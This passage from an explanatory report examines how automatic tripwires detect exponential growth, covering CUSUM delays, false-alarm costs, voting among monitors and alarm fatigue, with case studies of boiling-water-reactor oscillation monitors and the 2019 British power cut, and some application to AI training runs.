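where D is the average evidence per reading after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For growth in a metric with this kind of noise, D = g²/(2s²). Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become rare, and others later proved that a slight variant is exactly optimal by his measure.

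At 10% growth an hour, D is 0.454. If the operator accepts one false alarm a year on average, T is 8,760 and ln T is about 9.1, which gives a delay of 20 hours. By then the metric has grown from 100 to about 670. It reaches its damage limit of 10,000 after 48 hours of growth, which leaves 28 hours for the response. Reducing false alarms to one in ten years adds ln 10 / 0.454, or about five hours, to the delay.

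The logarithmic rule is approximate. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) uses a more detailed formula by David Siegmund. Under this formula, a threshold of 9.1 gives a false alarm only about once in seven years. Lowering it to 7.2 gives one a year and reduces the delay to 16 hours. The table applies the formula to two growth rates, with a CUSUM designed for each.

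| Average time between false alarms | Delay at 10% an hour (48 hours available) | Delay at 1% an hour (463 hours available) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 11 hours | 207 hours |
| One year | 16 hours | 585 hours |
| Ten years | 21 hours | 1,028 hours |
| 100 years | 26 hours | 1,490 hours |

At 1% growth, the delay exceeds the available time unless the operator accepts a false alarm about every six months, and even then no time is left to respond. The simple logarithmic rule gives a still longer delay, 1,834 hours for one false alarm a year, but Siegmund's formula is more reliable here. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes that formula as fairly accurate for small shifts.

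With one false alarm a year, the break-even growth rate is about 1.7% an hour. If the metric grows more slowly than that, it will typically reach the limit before the monitor raises an alarm.

The cause is accumulating noise. Over 463 hours, growth of 1% an hour raises the metric's logarithm by 4.6, while random changes typically add up to 2.1 in either direction. A metric with no tendency to grow would still drift from 100 to 10,000 within that time in about 3% of cases, and within a year in more than half. No growth threshold can reliably distinguish this drift from slow growth, so the system also needs a level threshold.

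Independent reading errors don't add up this way. After 463 hours, the metric has grown a hundredfold, but each reading is still only about 10% off. To find out which kind of noise a metric has, a designer can compare its typical change over a day with its typical change over an hour during a long steady period. The two are about equal if the errors are independent, while the daily change is about five times as large if the noise accumulates.

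Lorden's limit assumes that the designer knows how the metric behaves both before and after the change. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, call this the known drawback of CUSUM, because CUSUM performs worse when the assumptions are wrong. The sum designed for 10% growth tends to fall at any growth rate below about 4.9% an hour, so it would usually take a very long time to detect growth that slow. If the standard deviation of the hourly changes is 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1, a threshold of 9.1 gives a false alarm about every five days instead of every seven years.

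One remedy that Wang and Xie describe is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different change. With two CUSUMs, the false-alarm rate for each would have to be halved to keep the total within the permitted rate. At 10% growth, this adds ln 2 / 0.454, or 1.5 hours, to the detection delay, a small increase for covering a second growth rate.

### When a trip is worth its cost

Statistics alone can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable, because that depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability, given all the readings so far, that the system is unstable. Let C_trip be the cost of shutting down a stable system and C_harm the extra cost of leaving an unstable one running. Tripping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_trip, and not tripping has an expected cost of p × C_harm. A trip is therefore the cheaper choice when

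p > C_trip / (C_trip + C_harm).

If a spurious trip costs a company $50,000 in lost computing time and an uncontrolled instability costs $5 million, the company should shut the system down once the probability of a real instability exceeds about 1%. At that threshold, 99 trips out of 100 could be spurious and the tripwire would still break even.

The rule compares tripping now with never tripping, but a monitor can also wait for another reading. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a fuller calculation that starts from prior probabilities for the hypotheses and counts both the losses from wrong decisions and a fixed penalty for each further reading. For a tripwire, the penalty for waiting rises as time runs out. Early on, waiting another hour does little harm and may settle whether to trip. Once the response would take all the remaining time or more, waiting for another reading could incur the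 whole of C_harm, and the simple rule applies in full.

The rule works poorly when the harm is very large. If the harm is a million times as bad as a trip, the rule is to trip at any probability above one in a million. No one can estimate the stability of a new kind of system that precisely, so almost any fluctuation would justify a shutdown.

### How rare instabilities make most trips false

The probability p also depends on the base rate, which is how often instability occurs. Suppose one training run in 1,000 is unstable, and a tripwire stops 95% of unstable runs but also 2% of stable ones. Out of 100,000 runs, it stops 95 of the 100 unstable runs and 1,998 of the 99,900 stable ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 stopped runs, or about 1 in 22, were unstable.

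A more sensitive detector would hardly change this. Even if it stopped every unstable run, only 1 trip in 21 would be real. To make half the trips real, the designer has to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

Under the cost rule, if 1 in 22 trips is real, the average trip is worthwhile when C_harm is more than 21 times C_trip. An operator who sees 21 spurious trips for every real one may reasonably doubt the detector, although it could be set correctly under this rule.

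### Persistence, voting and an alarm before the trip

The simplest way to reduce spurious trips is to require several positive results in a row before the monitor acts. Zou and colleagues' worm detector required three high counts before it began to estimate growth. If a test has a 2% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, three positive results in a row occur by chance about eight times in a million. The reduction is much smaller if the tests share readings, as tests on overlapping time windows do.

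Requiring three positive results in a row delays detection and misses some real growth. In two extra hours, a metric growing at 10% an hour rises by 21%, but one growing at 100% an hour quadruples. A single low reading also resets the count, and a test that detects growth 95% of the time gives three positive results in a row only 86% of the time. CUSUM also requires persistent evidence, but a low reading reduces its sum without necessarily resetting it to zero.

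Voting uses several monitors at the same time, so it adds no delay. The table shows the result for three monitors with the error rates from the training-run example, assuming their errors are independent.

| Trip rule | Stable runs stopped | Unstable runs stopped | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 99.99% | 1.7% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 99.3% | 46% |
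| All three | 0.0008% | 86% | 99% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both false alarms and missed detections, because one faulty monitor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. The research reactor at MIT uses a stricter arrangement in which any one channel can shut it down. This makes sense where a spurious trip does little harm compared with a missed one.

Voting prevents fewer false alarms when the monitors' false alarms share a cause. Suppose each of three monitors has a false-alarm rate of 2%, and a quarter of those false alarms come from something that affects all three, such as a surge in customer demand. These shared alarms alone stop 0.5% of stable runs. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.57%, instead of the 0.12% it would be if the alarms were independent, and the share of trips that are real falls from 46% to about 15%. Adding more monitors of the same metric can't reduce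 the false-alarm rate below 0.5%.

Three thermometers protect against a broken thermometer but not against a harmless process that actually heats the vessel. Protecting against both requires monitors that measure different things. For example, a company could combine the number of active agents with the number of agents per customer request.

An alarm before the trip gives a person time to examine the evidence. With the CUSUM above, a company might set the alarm threshold for one false alarm a month and the trip threshold for one false trip in ten years. At 10% growth an hour, the alarm would come after about 11 hours and the trip after 21, which leaves ten hours for a duty officer who needs six. At 50% an hour, the gap would be about 1.4 hours, which is too short for the officer, so only the automatic trip could act in time. The arrangement also requires someone to be on duty day and night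 and to keep taking the alarm seriously after a dozen false alarms in a year.

### Testing many metrics at once

Sometimes nobody knows beforehand which metric will grow. Biosecurity researchers have proposed sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and looking for any sequence whose share grows exponentially. A new virus spreading through a city would produce such growth even if its genome had never been seen before. Every distinct sequence is a separate metric, and a single sample can contain millions of them.

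Suppose a laboratory tests a million sequences after every sample and reports those whose growth is three standard errors above zero. If none is growing, chance alone produces about 1,350 reports each time. To limit false reports to one in 100 rounds, the laboratory must raise the threshold to about 5.6 standard errors. Detecting the same growth then takes about one and a half times as many samples if reading errors are independent, or three and a half times as many if noise accumulates.

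Monitoring many metrics also lengthens CUSUM's delay. If a million sums together are to give one false alarm a year, each must give only one in a million years. At 10% growth an hour, this adds ln(1,000,000) / 0.454, or about 30 hours, to the delay, which then takes up nearly all of the 48 hours. Because the added delay grows with the logarithm of the number of metrics, monitoring a million metrics instead of one lengthens the delay only two- or threefold, but that may still make it too long. An AI company that monitored 10,000 customer accounts separately would add about 20 hours to its delay.

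The calculation treats the sequences as independent, although fragments of the same genome rise and fall together. Grouping them reduces the number of tests and makes a real signal clearer, because hundreds of fragments growing at the same rate are stronger evidence than one. Rare sequences remain difficult because a sequence that appears only four times in a sample has a random counting error of about 50%.

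A stricter threshold also doesn't filter out growth that is real but harmless or already familiar. Influenza grows exponentially every winter, and its sequences would pass any statistical test for growth. The laboratory has to identify each reported sequence and decide whether it matters, so the test can only prompt an investigation.

### What frequent false alarms do to people

An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it. In 1995 the psychologist James Bliss and two colleagues gave people a task and interrupted them with alarms, only some of which were genuine. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be genuine, which psychologists call probability matching. In 2007 Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared automated aids that raised many false alarms with aids that missed many faults, and found that the false alarms reduced people's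 overall performance more.

In the base-rate example, only 1 alarm in 22 is real. If duty officers behaved like Bliss's participants, they would investigate about 1 alarm in 22. Since they can't tell beforehand which alarms are real, they would investigate only about 4% of the unstable runs, although the detector reports 95% of them. An officer whose job is to check alarms may be more diligent than a laboratory volunteer with other work to do, but the calculation shows why designers can't judge a detector's sensitivity separately from its false alarms.

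An automatic tripwire works without anyone's attention, but people can still switch it off. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers may ignore or disable tripwires that seem to give false positives, with disastrous consequences. They raised this as a research question and had no data on how often it happens. They also feared that researchers would break a safeguard to get around a limitation in their tools. A developer who used the tripwire from the base-rate example on 1,000 training runs a year would lose about 20 healthy runs to false alarms and see about one real instability.

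The chance that staff will disable a tripwire changes which detector is best. A tripwire that stops 80% of unstable runs and stays on all year does better than one that stops 95% but is off for more than a sixth of the time. This also limits how far a designer should follow the cost rule. If the harm is very large, the rule gives a low threshold and frequent trips, but it leaves out the chance that staff will respond by disconnecting the monitor. Staff are more likely to tolerate spurious trips if each one causes little disruption, for example because a run can resume from a recent saved copy.

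### Measuring what a monitor is worth

Detection and false-alarm rates describe the monitor, but an operator needs to know what it does to the whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. They score the system's safety and its progress with its task, and average both scores over the situations in which it operates:

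- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score of a system that makes no errors minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the task score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that the system would have without a monitor.

Guerin and colleagues tested a simulated car that brakes when an image-recognition model detects a pedestrian in its path. They added a monitor that stopped the car if the camera image had too little contrast or if objects appeared in it implausibly. They first scored the monitor on each image separately, using 53 drives with image faults such as smoke, rain and glare. The monitor seemed to remove about three quarters of the hazard with only a 6.5% loss of availability.

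They then scored whole drives, and the result was much worse. Without the monitor, 15% of the drives ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but cut driving time by 80%. A stop ended the drive, so one false alarm near the beginning lost the rest of the driving time. A false alarm that permanently stopped an AI training run would likewise lose the rest of the run. The accident figures are very uncertain, because 15% of 53 drives is only about eight accidents.

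Another of their experiments shows that a false alarm can reduce safety. A drone that had lost its position had to choose a place to land, and a monitor rejected places that looked dangerous. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by each place it accepted or rejected, but about a third when judged by where the drone finally landed. When the monitor wrongly rejected a good landing place, there was sometimes no other, and the drone had to switch off its motors and come down by parachute wherever it was. A tripwire has the same weakness if shutting the system down is dangerous.

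In the base-rate example, with each run scored as a whole, the safety gain is 0.00095 averted instabilities per run, the residual hazard is 0.00005, and the availability cost is about 0.02 lost runs. The monitor is worth having if 0.00095 × C_harm is greater than 0.02 × C_trip, which again means the harm must be more than about 21 times as costly as a spurious trip.

Guerin and colleagues caution that such results hold only for the particular system and conditions of the test. Measuring the safety gain directly is also slow when instability is rare. If one run in 1,000 is unstable, a developer would need 100,000 ordinary runs to observe about 100 unstable ones. It is more practical to cause instabilities on purpose, as Schmidt and colleagues did by switching off their reactor's thermostat, but a deliberate fault may be easier to detect than an unforeseen one.

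## How do nuclear reactors shut down on a growing oscillation?

Boiling water reactors can become unstable, with their power swinging up and down every few seconds and each swing larger than the last. Many have a system that detects these growing swings in the power signal and automatically shuts the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual *Power Oscillations* lists 25 American reactors with such a system.

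### How steam makes the power oscillate

In a boiling water reactor, water flows upward between the fuel rods and partly turns to steam. The water slows the neutrons, which helps them split more nuclei, so more steam means less power.

When the flow into a bundle of fuel rods dips briefly, the same heat boils more of the water, and the extra steam travels up the bundle as a region of low density, called a density wave. Steam increases the resistance to flow, most of all near the outlet, so much of the extra resistance comes after a delay. If the delay is long enough, the total resistance falls while the inlet flow is rising, and vice versa. Each change in flow then reinforces itself, and the oscillation grows.

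The neutrons can make this worse. More steam lowers the power, which would normally steady the reactor, but the fuel takes 6 to 10 seconds to transfer a change in power to the water. Because of this extra delay, the correction can come at the wrong moment and strengthen the wave.

The oscillation grows exponentially at first, then other effects limit it and it settles at a constant size that can be many times the reactor's full power, according to the NRC manual. Long before that, a film of steam may cover some fuel rods at each peak and stop the water from cooling them properly. Engineers set the safety limit in terms of the critical power ratio, which is the power at which the film would start to form divided by the actual power. The reactor has to shut down before the ratio falls to that limit.

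### From the decay ratio to a growth rate

The decay ratio shows how much the oscillation grows from one peak to the next, measured from the signal's average. If the peaks are T seconds apart, the growth rate of the oscillation is

g = ln(decay ratio) / T.

The formula has the same form as the one linking a chain reaction's growth rate to its multiplication factor and generation time. With a decay ratio of 1.2 and a period of 2 seconds, the growth rate g is 0.091 per second. An oscillation of 2% of full power must grow 25-fold to reach 50%, which takes ln 25 / 0.091, or about 35 seconds. The table shows the same calculation for other decay ratios.

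| Decay ratio | Growth rate per second | Doubling time | Time from 2% to 50% of full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.024 | 28 seconds | 132 seconds |
| 1.1 | 0.048 | 15 seconds | 68 seconds |
| 1.2 | 0.091 | 7.6 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 1.5 | 0.203 | 3.4 seconds | 16 seconds |

The power of a healthy reactor also oscillates. Its control systems constantly adjust valves and pumps, which at many plants makes the power swing slowly by a few percent to 15%. These swings normally don't grow, so their size alone doesn't show whether the core is stable.

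### How averaging hid the instability

A large boiling water reactor has up to 172 neutron detectors inside the core. Older protection systems combined their readings into a few averaged signals and shut the reactor down if an average rose too high. This works if the whole core oscillates together. But sometimes one half of the core rises in power while the other half falls, and the changes largely cancel in the average.

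In tests at the Caorso plant in Italy, after two instability shutdowns in 1982 and 1983, local detectors showed swings of 60% from trough to peak, while the averaged signals showed only 12%. At a decay ratio of 1.2 and a period of 2 seconds, an oscillation takes about 18 seconds to grow by that factor of five. A threshold on the averaged signal would be crossed that much later than the same threshold on the local ones, which is about half of the 35 seconds in the example above.

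In 1984 General Electric (GE), which designed these reactors, advised plants to avoid combining high power with low flow, and to insert control rods if they did so by accident. Plants largely ignored the advice, according to the NRC training slides *Power Oscillations*, which have the same title as the manual.

On 9 March 1988, a technician at LaSalle Unit 2 in Illinois made a valve error that stopped both of the pumps recirculating water through the core. The error also led to the loss of the heaters for the incoming water, whose temperature fell by 45 °F (25 °C) in four minutes, pushing the core further towards instability. Between four and five minutes after the error, the averaged power was swinging between 25% and 50% every two or three seconds. The reactor shut down automatically at seven minutes, when the averaged signal reached a fixed limit of 118%. The oscillation had been visible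 in that signal for at least two minutes by then.

The plant owners' group then studied whether the existing protection was sufficient. According to *GEH Simplified Stability Solution (GS3)* by Vedovi, Vreeland and colleagues (2013), the group concluded that a limit on average power might not protect the fuel if parts of the core oscillated out of step. It wanted a new shutdown that was fast, automatic and independent of the operators.

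One way was to calculate which combinations of power and flow are likely to be unstable and shut the reactor down as soon as it enters that region. This needs no analysis of the signal, but it depends on drawing the region correctly. In 1991 the Caorso reactor became unstable during a startup, at roughly 40% of full power and 31% of full flow, which suggested that the region NRC had defined after LaSalle was too small. The oscillation kept growing even as the operator inserted control rods and the average power fell. In 1992 a reactor in Washington State also oscillated during a startup. It was using a mixture of two fuel types that was less stable than either alone, and again the region may have been too small.

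The method also shuts down reactors that are not oscillating. Vedovi and colleagues point out that every shutdown strains and ages the plant. A system that waits for an oscillation gives operators time, often several minutes, to move the reactor out of the region. In the NRC manual, only two reactors shut down automatically on entering the region, while 25 wait for an oscillation.

### The three detection algorithms

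An oscillation power range monitor detects the oscillation. It avoids the averaging problem by combining only three or four neighbouring detectors into a "cell". Each of its four channels has between 18 and 33 cells spread across the core. The monitor filters out fast noise, compares each cell's signal with its own recent average and applies three algorithms to the result.

The amplitude algorithm trips the reactor only after the signal rises through a threshold, falls back through it and rises through it again. A single spike rises and falls only once, so it can't cause a trip. Random fluctuations could cross a low threshold several times, so designers set the threshold well above them, which makes the algorithm act late.

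The growth algorithm compares each peak with the one before and trips if the increase exceeds a set amount. It doesn't trip on a large but steady oscillation, such as one from a badly tuned controller. But because it uses only two peaks, it is unreliable while the oscillation is small. At a decay ratio of 1.2, a peak of 2% is followed by one of 2.4%, and ordinary noise can easily produce a difference of 0.4%.

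The period algorithm measures the time between peaks. Random noise produces peaks at irregular intervals, while a density wave produces them at nearly equal ones, because each wave takes about the same time to pass through the core. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Measure the interval between two successive peaks. Ignore it if it is shorter than about 1 second or longer than about 3.5 seconds, since a density wave would not have such a period.
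2. Use the first acceptable interval as the base period.
3. Add one to a count for every further interval that matches the base period within a tolerance. Reset the count if an interval does not match.
4. Trip when the count and the size of the oscillation have both reached their limits.

For example, with a tolerance of 0.05 seconds, intervals of 2.00, 2.03, 1.98 and 2.02 seconds bring the count to three. If the next interval is 2.08 seconds, the count resets.

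The tolerance determines how easily noise can be mistaken for an oscillation. Suppose noise produced intervals spread evenly between 1 and 3.5 seconds. With a tolerance of 0.05 seconds, an interval would match the base period 4% of the time, and six matches in a row would occur about once in 240 million attempts. With a tolerance of 0.3 seconds, they would occur about once in 5,000. Real noise matches more often, because the filter and the core itself both make certain intervals more common, but a wider tolerance still makes false matches more likely.

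The NRC manual calls the period algorithm the most sensitive of the three. A core's swings become more regular as its decay ratio approaches 1, so regular timing can appear while the oscillation is still barely larger than the noise, and even before it starts to grow. The algorithm needs the condition on size because a small, regular oscillation may be harmless.

Plants rely on the period algorithm alone to demonstrate to the NRC that their fuel is protected. Vedovi and colleagues describe the amplitude and growth algorithms as additional defences. The growth threshold is therefore only a backup, even for an instability that grows exponentially for reasons engineers understand.

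### When the monitor is active and how its channels combine

The monitor can trip the reactor only when power is above 30% and flow through the core is below 60%. More power produces more steam, and slower flow lengthens the delay before the steam reaches the outlet, so both make an oscillation more likely to grow. Reactors usually enter this region when recirculation pumps stop or slow down, because the flow then drops further than the power.

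Outside the monitor's operating region, instability is so rare that most trips would be spurious. Plants that use the period algorithm only to supplement an exclusion region limit where it runs mainly to avoid false alarms at very low power during startup. The restriction means the monitor offers no protection if the core becomes unstable outside its operating region.

One cell is enough to trip its channel, so averaging can't mask a local oscillation. Depending on the plant, the reactor shuts down when any two of the four channels trip, or when at least one trips in each of two pairs. Like two-out-of-three voting, both arrangements tolerate one faulty channel.

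### The defect notices of 2002

In 2002 GE reported two possible faults in the period algorithm, under a federal rule that obliges suppliers to disclose defects.

In NRC's *Part 21 Report* (1 October 2002), the company warned that the count might reset during a real instability. After the pumps stop, the flow and temperature in the core keep changing, so the oscillation's period can drift from the base period. The design relied on the count reaching its limit before the oscillation reached its size limit. If the count reset late, the oscillation could exceed the size limit while the algorithm was still counting.

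GE then simulated pump failures with tolerances of 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds. GE Nuclear Energy's *Part 21 Report* (2002), the final assessment of 18 November, found that an unlucky reset could delay a cell's trip by 10 to 12 seconds. At a decay ratio of 1.2 and a period of 2 seconds, the oscillation would grow to 2.5 to 3 times its original size in that time. But the cells did not all reset at the same moment, and one cell is enough to trip a channel. GE concluded that the resets would not significantly delay the shutdown and were not a reportable defect, although it advised plants to reconsider the smallest permitted tolerance.

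Four days later GE reported a definite defect, as NRC's *Part 21 Report* (2002) of 22 November shows. The licensing documents gave 1.0 to 1.4 seconds as the typical range for the shortest oscillation period the algorithm would accept. But at the higher flows in the monitored region, water moves through the core so quickly that a real oscillation could have a period below 1.4 seconds. A monitor set to 1.4 seconds would have ignored that oscillation, however large it became. GE told plants to use 1.2 seconds or less and recommended 1.0. It did not expect fuel to fail, because operators would have many minutes to act.

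### Nine Mile Point 2 and Perry

On 24 July 2003, a power supply failed at Nine Mile Point Unit 2 in New York State while the reactor was at full power. Three of the four instruments that measured steam flow stopped working, so the control system reduced the water supply to the reactor. The recirculation pumps switched to slow speed, and power fell to 50%. At 5:57 a.m. the oscillation monitor shut the reactor down. The operators had observed no oscillation, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 25, 2003*. NRC's inspection report, *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station* (2003), confirms that the monitor caused the shutdown and that the unit returned to service on 3 August.

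The instability was a real, slowly growing oscillation of the whole core, and the monitor stopped it well before the safety limit. But the plant's report to the regulator, Constellation Energy Group's *Oscillation Power Range Monitor Inoperable Due to Non-Conservative Settings For Adjustable Parameters* (2003), describes a serious fault. In many cells the oscillation reached the size limit before the count reached its limit, because the count kept resetting. The filter let through noise up to about 3 hertz, although the oscillation was at about half a hertz. With a tolerance of only 50 milliseconds, this noise could shift the apparent peaks enough to reset the count.

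GE could no longer confirm that the monitor would act in time for every expected instability. On 2 October the plant declared all four channels inoperable and judged that they had been inoperable since April 2000, when it first activated the trip. GE's reassurance the previous November had relied on different cells resetting at different times. At Nine Mile Point, all four channels had the same unsuitable settings, so no voting rule could correct the problem.

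At the Perry plant in Ohio, both recirculation pumps unexpectedly switched to slow speed at 11:45 p.m. on 23 December 2004. Power dropped from 100% to about 44%, then rose slowly to about 55%. The oscillation monitor gave an alarm at 11:48, which cleared, and three more at 11:51, 11:52 and 11:54. Operators saw no oscillation on their own instruments after any of the four alarms. The monitor shut the reactor down at 11:54. A later review of the monitor's data found that it had worked as designed.

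The alarms began six minutes before the shutdown. The operators might have avoided it by inserting control rods promptly, but they lacked the training and procedures to do so. The plant put the trip into service more than three years after installing the monitor, and by then the process that would have checked the operators' training had closed. An alarm before a trip helps only if people know how to respond and believe the alarm even when their other instruments do not confirm it.

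By 2012 this type of system had more than 200 reactor-years of operation in the United States, according to *Analysis of BWR OPRM plant data and detection algorithms with DSSPP*, a GE Hitachi conference paper. The paper introduced software that runs recorded signals from real instabilities through the algorithms with different settings, so that engineers can look for settings that avoid spurious trips.

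### Proving that the trip comes in time

A plant must show its regulator that the trip will protect the fuel, but real instabilities are too rare to provide the evidence. NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation for Framatome Inc. Topical Report ANP-10344P, Revision 0*, a review of a newer method from the fuel supplier Framatome, explains how the standard calculation works:

1. Calculate how far the critical power ratio is above its limit when the oscillation begins, for example after both recirculation pumps have stopped.
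2. Create artificial oscillations whose growth rates and other properties come from assumed probability distributions. Apply the detection algorithm to them, and find the size that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of oscillations will not exceed before the reactor shuts down.
3. Convert that size into a reduction of the critical power ratio, and check that the margin from step 1 covers it.

The assumed growth rates matter because the algorithm has to count a fixed number of periods. Suppose an oscillation starts at 2% of full power and the algorithm needs ten periods to confirm it. By then, the oscillation would have reached about 3% at a decay ratio of 1.05, 12% at 1.2, and 115% at 1.5. The result therefore depends mostly on how often the assumed distribution produces very fast growth, and engineers have the fewest real events to check that against.

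The calculation compensates for this by cautiously assuming that the decay ratio is constant from the start. After a real pump failure, the ratio begins at 1 and rises gradually as the incoming water cools, so the oscillation grows slowly at first and the algorithm has time to count. If the ratio rose evenly to 1.2 over the ten periods, the oscillation in the example would reach about 6% instead of 12%.

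The conversion in step 3 has caused more trouble. It relies on a correlation between the size of an oscillation and the loss of critical power ratio, and Vedovi and colleagues report that deficiencies in this correlation led to a formal defect notice. Nine Mile Point 2 had already declared all its monitor channels inoperable in 2001 because the analysis behind their trip settings was not conservative enough, according to NRC's *Part 21 Report* on the case. Even a detector that works correctly can trip too late if someone has overestimated how much growth the system can withstand.

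Framatome's newer method replaces the three steps with a simulation of the whole event, from the pump failure to the shutdown. It runs the simulation many times with randomly varied physical properties and includes the period algorithm in the model. The growth rates therefore come from the simulated physics instead of an assumed distribution. The uncertainty is then in the physical model and the range of its inputs.

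### Counting the cells that agree

As owners raised reactor power and reduced coolant flow, instabilities could grow faster. GE developed a detection method called confirmation density for these conditions, and the NRC approved it in 2006. The review appears in GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *General Electric Boiling Water Reactor Detect and Suppress Solution* (2008).

The method still counts matching periods in each cell, then calculates the fraction of a channel's cells that have reached the required count. The channel trips if that fraction is high enough and at least one of those cells shows an oscillation above a low size limit. Noise in one part of the core rarely produces regular periods in many cells at once, while a real instability makes them oscillate at the same frequency. The fraction stays at zero in a stable core and jumps to one when the core becomes unstable.

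Because agreement among cells provides most of the evidence, the monitor trips within a few periods of detecting fast growth, before the swings are much larger than the noise. The low size limit prevents trips on regular but harmless ripples. The filter removes noise above 1 hertz, compared with 3 hertz at Nine Mile Point. The older amplitude, growth and period algorithms keep running as a backup.

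The review also changed the role of the operators. In 2002 GE had expected them to have many minutes to act if the monitor failed. By 2006 GE and NRC agreed that operators could not act fast enough at the higher powers and lower flows. If the new monitor is out of service, a plant may rely on manual procedures alone for only 12 hours. After that it must either turn on a backup that automatically shuts the reactor down if it enters the unstable region, or reduce power enough that a pump failure would not take the reactor there immediately. Without the automatic backup, the plant has 120 days to repair the monitor.

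### Why reactors are a favourable case

Engineers know what causes the oscillation, so they know what the signal should look like. The time that water takes to pass through the core sets the period, so the monitor can ignore signals with periods longer than about 3.5 seconds or shorter than about 1 second. This excludes most electrical noise and the slow swings from control systems. Engineers can also provoke the oscillation safely. In early tests, GE disturbed the pressure with a turbine valve and kept the resulting power swings within 15%.

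The reactor also has a safe state to go to. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still needs cooling afterwards, but the plant has ordinary equipment for that. At Perry, all the rods went in, and neither the emergency cooling system nor the safety relief valves had to operate.

A late trip does not immediately cause a disaster. The safety limit is conservative, and if steam briefly covered a fuel rod, water would wet it again about two seconds later, on the next swing. Constellation Energy Group judged that the faulty monitor at Nine Mile Point had a negligible effect on the plant's overall risk, even though its settings had been wrong for more than three years before a real instability revealed the error.

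## What happened when power grids and stock markets relied on automatic cut-offs?

Power grids and stock markets are harder to protect than nuclear reactors because a cut-off can push the metric further in the wrong direction. Disconnecting a generator from a grid that is short of power makes the shortage worse. Traders who know that the market will close at a certain price may hurry to sell before it does. When a reactor trips, the rest of the grid normally makes up for the lost power, and the chain reaction stops regardless of what people expect.

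### Relays that disconnect small generators

Britain's mains electricity alternates at a frequency of about 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand.

Solar farms and other small generators usually feed local distribution networks. If a fault cuts a local network off from the rest of the country, its generators could keep it running as a separate island, which is dangerous for repair crews who assume that the lines are dead. Each generator therefore has a relay that disconnects it when it detects signs of an island. Supply and demand in an island rarely match, which makes the frequency change, so a rate-of-change relay trips if the frequency rises or falls too fast. Many older relays of this type are set to 0.125 Hz per second, which is a growth threshold of 0.25% a second in either direction. Another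 type, the vector shift relay, trips if the timing of the voltage wave suddenly jumps.

According to guidance from National Grid ESO, which ran the British transmission system in 2019, faults elsewhere on the grid should not trigger this protection. But a rate-of-change relay measures only frequency, which also falls quickly if a large power station fails hundreds of miles away.

The speed of the fall depends on the grid's inertia. The heavy rotors of conventional power stations store energy as they spin and release some of it when the frequency drops. Just after a loss of generation, before any backup responds,

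rate of fall = 50 × P / (2E),

where P is the lost power in gigawatts (GW) and E is the stored energy in gigawatt-seconds. This is a form of the swing equation, on which the company's successor bases its frequency model, according to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026). The table shows what the equation implies for two relay settings.

| Stored energy, GW-seconds | Rate of fall after losing 1 GW | Loss that triggers a 0.125 Hz/s relay | Loss that triggers a 1 Hz/s relay |
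|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.08 Hz/s | 1.5 GW | 12 GW |
| 200 | 0.125 Hz/s | 1.0 GW | 8 GW |
| 120 | 0.21 Hz/s | 0.6 GW | 4.8 GW |
| 102 | 0.25 Hz/s | 0.5 GW | 4.1 GW |

Wind and solar farms add little inertia, so as they replaced conventional power stations, smaller and smaller losses could trigger the old relays. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) describes the 0.125 setting as a practical limit on how fast the frequency of the whole system could change. The operator had to keep the system within that limit. According to the energy regulator's investigation, *9 August 2019 power outage report* (Ofgem, 2020), the operator reduced the output of a group of generators near Saltend, in Yorkshire, to 969 megawatts (MW) that day, partly so that losing them all at once would not trigger the relays.

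### The power cut of 9 August 2019

At 4:52 pm on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection equipment cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, as it does in most thunderstorms. The table combines the timeline in National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) with Ofgem's findings, and uses the lower estimates for the small generators.

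| Time after the strike | Event | Generation lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Vector shift relays disconnect small generators (150 MW) | 150 MW |
| About 1 second | Hornsea wind farm (737 MW) and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station (244 MW) stop supplying power | 1,131 MW |
| About 1 second | Rate-of-change relays disconnect more small generators (350 MW) | 1,481 MW |
| 25 seconds | Backup power stops the fall at 49.1 Hz | 1,481 MW |
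| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips (210 MW) | 1,691 MW |
| 58 to 76 seconds | More small generators trip at 49 Hz (200 MW) | 1,891 MW |
| 76 seconds | At 48.8 Hz, relays start to disconnect customers | more than 1,891 MW |

Ofgem estimates that the rate-of-change relays, set at 0.125 Hz per second, cut off 350 to 430 MW of generation "unnecessarily", since the generators were still connected to the national grid. Their loss made the frequency fall about a third faster, which could have triggered relays with slightly higher settings. The operator held only 1,000 MW of automatic backup, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected.

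The power cut might not have happened without the rate-of-change relays. The backup stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz even with 1,481 MW missing. If those relays had not tripped, the total loss after the gas turbine failed would have been about 1,340 MW, so the frequency would probably have stayed above 49 Hz. The next group of small generators would then have stayed connected, and the grid might never have reached 48.8 Hz. This calculation is rough because network companies did not measure most small generators in real time. Ofgem estimates the total lost from small generators at 1,300 to 1,500 MW, possibly more than the 1,378 MW lost from the two large power stations.

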